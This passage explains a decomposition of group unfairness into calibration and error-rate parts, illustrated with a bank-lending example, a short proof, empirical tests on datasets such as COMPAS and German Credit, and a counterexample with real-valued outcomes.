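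For the bank, let PPV be the share of approved applicants who repay, and FOR the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Let $\Delta$ denote the value in group $a$ minus the value in group $b$. Then

$$\underbrace{v_1\,\Delta\text{PPV} + v_0\,\Delta\text{FOR}}_{\text{calibration part}} + \underbrace{(\text{PPV} - \text{FOR})\,(w_1\,\Delta\text{TPR} + w_0\,\Delta\text{FPR})}_{\text{error-rate part}} = \text{MSE} \times \big(P[A=a \mid Y=1] - P[A=a \mid Y=0]\big).$$

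The weights $v$ and $w$ are larger when a decision or outcome is common and includes many people from both groups. MSE is the mean squared error from using the shares PPV and FOR to predict repayment. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. A bank cannot change the difference in group shares, so it can reduce the budget only by making better predictions.

The lending example shows the equation at work:

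| | Original decisions | After equalising error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 24% | 27.3% |
| Gaps in TPR and FPR | 10 points each | 0 |
| Gaps in PPV and FOR | 10 points each | 16 points each |
| Error-rate part | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Calibration part | 0.0240 | 0.0397 |
| Total | 0.0365 | 0.0397 |

Post-processing removed the error-rate gaps, but now 80% of approved applicants in group $a$ repay, compared with 64% in group $b$. The total also rose because the random changes made the decisions less accurate.

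The proof splits the covariance between outcome and group in two steps. Let $Z$ be the score, let $G$ be 1 for members of group $a$ and 0 for everyone else, and call the calibration part $\delta_C$ and the error-rate part $\delta_B$. Overall calibration gives $\text{Cov}(Y, G) = \delta_C + \text{Cov}(Z, G)$. Splitting the last term by outcome gives $\text{Cov}(Z, G) = \delta_B + \text{Cov}(E[Z \mid Y], E[G \mid Y])$. Combining the two,

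$$\delta_B + \delta_C = \text{Cov}\big(Y - E[Z \mid Y],\; E[G \mid Y]\big),$$

which for yes/no outcomes simplifies to the budget above.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and the bank marketing data. They ran exponentiated gradient with five different constraints, four methods from AIF360, and logistic regression with a penalty on the error-rate part. Methods that reduced one part tended to increase the other. They also tended to reduce accuracy, which increased the total. As the penalty weight grew, the error-rate part shrank while miscalibration between groups increased. Penalizing only the gap among people with positive outcomes also shrank the gap among people with negative outcomes on some datasets, but reversed the direction of that second gap on COMPAS.

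The equation adds signed differences, so a gap that favours group $a$ among repayers can cancel one that favours group $b$ among defaulters, and a small total does not guarantee fairness. A less accurate model could therefore have a larger total but smaller absolute gaps. The equation also has no term for demographic parity. It supports improving accuracy as a way to relax the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but a bank still has to decide which gaps matter most.

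Similar conflicts appear in applied work. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) predicted which American patients would stop treatment for opioid use disorder early. Their models overestimated this risk for Black patients. Reweighting, constrained training and adjusted cut-offs all reduced particular gaps, but often raised error rates in other subgroups or lowered overall performance.

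The conflict can disappear for real-valued outcomes. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model's only input is whether a person's outcome is above 0.5. It predicts 0.75 for those above and 0.25 for those below. Group $a$ makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and membership has no other connection to the outcome. Everyone with the same outcome then gets the same prediction, and among people with the same prediction, the average outcome is the same in both groups. The model meets both conditions exactly, although its predictions are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ.
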